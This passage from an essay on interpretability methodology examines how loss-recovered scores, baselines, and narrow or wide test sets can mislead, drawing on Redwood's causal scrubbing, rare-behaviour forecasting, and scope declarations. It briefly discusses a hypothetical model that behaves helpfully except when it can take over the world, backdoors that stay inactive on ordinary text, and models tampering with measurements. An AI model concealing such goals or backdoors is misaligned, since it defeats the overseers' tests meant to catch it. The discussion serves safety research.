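Sometimes the question is narrow, as when investigators want to know why a deployed model gave a harmful answer to a particular prompt. An explanation of one prompt has almost no coverage, but that isn't a flaw if nobody uses it to predict the model's other answers. The Redwood researcher gave questions like this as a reason to study narrow inputs in real models, but expected that the answers would usually have to mention the model's broader behavior.

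Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to show the limits of different interpretability claims. If a model's activations at some layer predict whether it will refuse a request, that layer contains information about refusal but may not compute the decision. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal on the prompts tested, but perhaps not on new attacks. If a particular change would have made the model refuse one harmful request, that result applies only to that run.

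A claim about a single run can be true, but it is the easiest kind to get right for the wrong reason. Many different changes to one activation can produce the same answer, so finding one that works is weak evidence of what normally causes the behaviour. Small edits to the prompt are a better test. In the CHIVE experiment, for example, renaming the "max" and "min" parameters gave good evidence about what caused Gemma's mistake in that conversation, even though it didn't identify a mechanism inside the model.

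In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, participants discussed similar questions, such as why a model refused a harmless request. One proposed standard was that the explanation should let researchers write innocent-looking prompts that the model will refuse. A description fitted to the original prompt would probably fail this test, which requires predictions about new inputs. The participants also wanted comparisons with simpler methods, such as training a probe or experimenting with prompts.

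In a later review of causal scrubbing, Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, wrote that he doubted anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model more complex than a toy, and that he no longer expected interpretability research to do so. He recommended judging methods by whether they help with a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with measurements. This avoids the question of what a fidelity percentage means, but success on the task doesn't show that the explanation is true.

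### What an average hides

Testing on more varied inputs addresses Olah's arithmetic problem, but averaging over them can still hide the cases that matter most. *vojtakovarik's shortform* describes a hypothetical superintelligent model that acts as a helpful assistant except when it has a chance to take over the world. The explanation "it acts as a helpful assistant" would account for all of the model's loss on any test set without such a chance, and nobody knows in advance which inputs would provide one.

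Including those rare inputs at their natural frequency wouldn't help much. If one token in a million came from such an input, and the explanation added 10 units of loss there, the average loss would rise by only 0.00001, which is too little to show in a score reported to the nearest percentage point.

Some replies defended the percentage of loss explained as a measure of progress. They argued that explaining a high percentage in terms humans understand would be impressive on tasks where people don't already know a good algorithm. vojtakovarik accepted this and narrowed the original claim from saying the percentage was a bad metric to saying it wasn't enough for a guarantee.

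Another reply was that interpretability researchers try to explain a model's internals as well as its behaviour. A good account of this model's internals would include the part that checks whether the model can take over. That part might run on ordinary inputs, even if the result is nearly always no, so researchers could find it without seeing a takeover attempt. A commenter argued similarly that explaining 99.9% of the loss, and confirming the explanation with causal scrubbing, would probably cover almost everything interesting that training had put into the model. But the commenter warned that the other 0.1% could be decisive, or that someone could have inserted a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. The defence works only if the dangerous mechanism is active on ordinary text, and a backdoor may be inactive there.

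Greenblatt roughly calculated that an explanation that recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a baseline of simple word statistics, would perform no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation could therefore recover 90% and still leave out everything that made GPT-4 more capable than its predecessor. He suggested that researchers might need to explain about 99%.

Nanda was unconvinced that the threshold had to be so high. He thought the important differences between the two models were concentrated in a few places in the text where GPT-4 was right and GPT-3.5 was wrong. He also thought some of the lost performance could come from ablation putting the model into unusual states, which would make a good explanation look worse than it is. If he is right about the first point, a narrow test on tasks that only GPT-4 can do would be more informative than an average over web text.

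Shlegeris's best example of a wide test concerned a single attention head in GPT-2 small, which makes the model less likely to repeat words already in the text. This explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect on the loss across the full data distribution. A more specific version, which also described what determines where the head attends, recovered only 30% to 40%. Shlegeris thought both figures were too low for a complete explanation.

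### Worse than a constant guess

Loss recovered also depends on its baseline, even when the inputs are wide. If a language model has a loss of 2, zeroing its activations gives 13, and an explanation's reconstruction gives 3, the explanation recovers about 91%. But the probability that the model typically gives the actual next token falls from about 14% to about 5% with the reconstruction. The baseline loss of 13 is also worse than giving every token the same probability, which would produce a loss of about 10.8 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

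Redwood's parenthesis experiment is an even clearer case. About 26% of the test strings were balanced, so a constant guess that every string has a 26% chance of being balanced has a loss of

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) = 0.573$$

The published percentages use a much worse baseline. Redwood shuffled the correct labels but left the model's answers unchanged. Because the model was very confident, many of its answers became confidently wrong. The table shows the constant guess on the same scale.

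| What makes the predictions | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0.0003 | 100% |
| A simple early version of the explanation | 0.53 | 88% |
| A constant guess | 0.573 | 87% |
| The more detailed explanation | 1.22 | 72% |
| The original model with shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% |

The constant guess ignores the string, yet it scores 15 points higher than the detailed explanation. Redwood acknowledged that it should have included this comparison, but defended the result on the grounds that causal scrubbing leaves the model as confident as before, so every mistake adds a lot to the loss, while a constant guess is less confident. Redwood expected that adjusting the scrubbed model's confidence would bring its loss well below the constant's. That seems plausible, and it would have been a fairer comparison, but the percentage alone can't show whether Redwood is right. Readers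 also need the raw losses and the score of a simple rule.

### Inputs that haven't arrived yet

Even a large sample of real use may not contain the inputs that matter. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluation sets usually have hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If one query in a million causes a certain failure, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of including such a query, but a billion queries would include about a thousand.

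To forecast these failures, Jones and colleagues estimate each test query's probability of causing the behaviour, including queries that didn't cause it when first tried, and extrapolate from the ten highest values. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. A trial with real users can make this assumption more accurate, but it can't anticipate how use will change later. The forecasts also estimate only how likely a behaviour is, so an explanation of the behaviour would need separate testing.

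Researchers could instead look for rare cases deliberately. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of sampling realistic transcripts in which a model shows a chosen behaviour. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model, keeps the transcripts that show the behaviour, and fine-tunes the model on them. These transcripts could help test explanations, if researchers report the results separately from the average over ordinary text. But someone has to choose the behaviour first, so the search can't cover failures that nobody has thought of.

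### What a narrow claim should declare

Since no test covers every future input, researchers should state the limits of their evidence. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that papers state whether they are making a causal claim, what strategy and assumptions support it, what would count against each main assumption, and how the conclusions would change if that assumption were false. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They report the same absence in a larger set of 30 papers, but this adds little evidence because the assessors saw only abstracts and basic details.

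Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as going beyond what the method showed. The figure is rough because language models did much of the classification, and estimates from seven models run separately ranged from 34% to 66%. The paper also includes a checklist on which researchers list the alternatives they haven't ruled out and complete the sentence "This applies to: (and not beyond)".

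Stating the scope doesn't make a vacuous score informative, so a useful declaration has to cover the test as well as the inputs. For the name circuit, it might look like this:

| What to declare | The name circuit |
|---|---|
| Model and inputs | GPT-2 small, on 15 templates in which one of two names occurs twice |
| Coverage | Unknown, but probably a tiny share of web text |
| Behaviour explained | Why the model prefers one name to the other, but not why it predicts a name at all |
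| What the test leaves running | All the MLPs, and any information that is constant across the reference prompts |
| Raw scores | A logit difference of 3.10 for the circuit and 3.56 for the full model |
| Rivals not ruled out | A simpler circuit that came closer to the full model's score |
| Known gaps | How some heads behave when both names occur twice, and large errors on some prompts about a kiss or a necklace |
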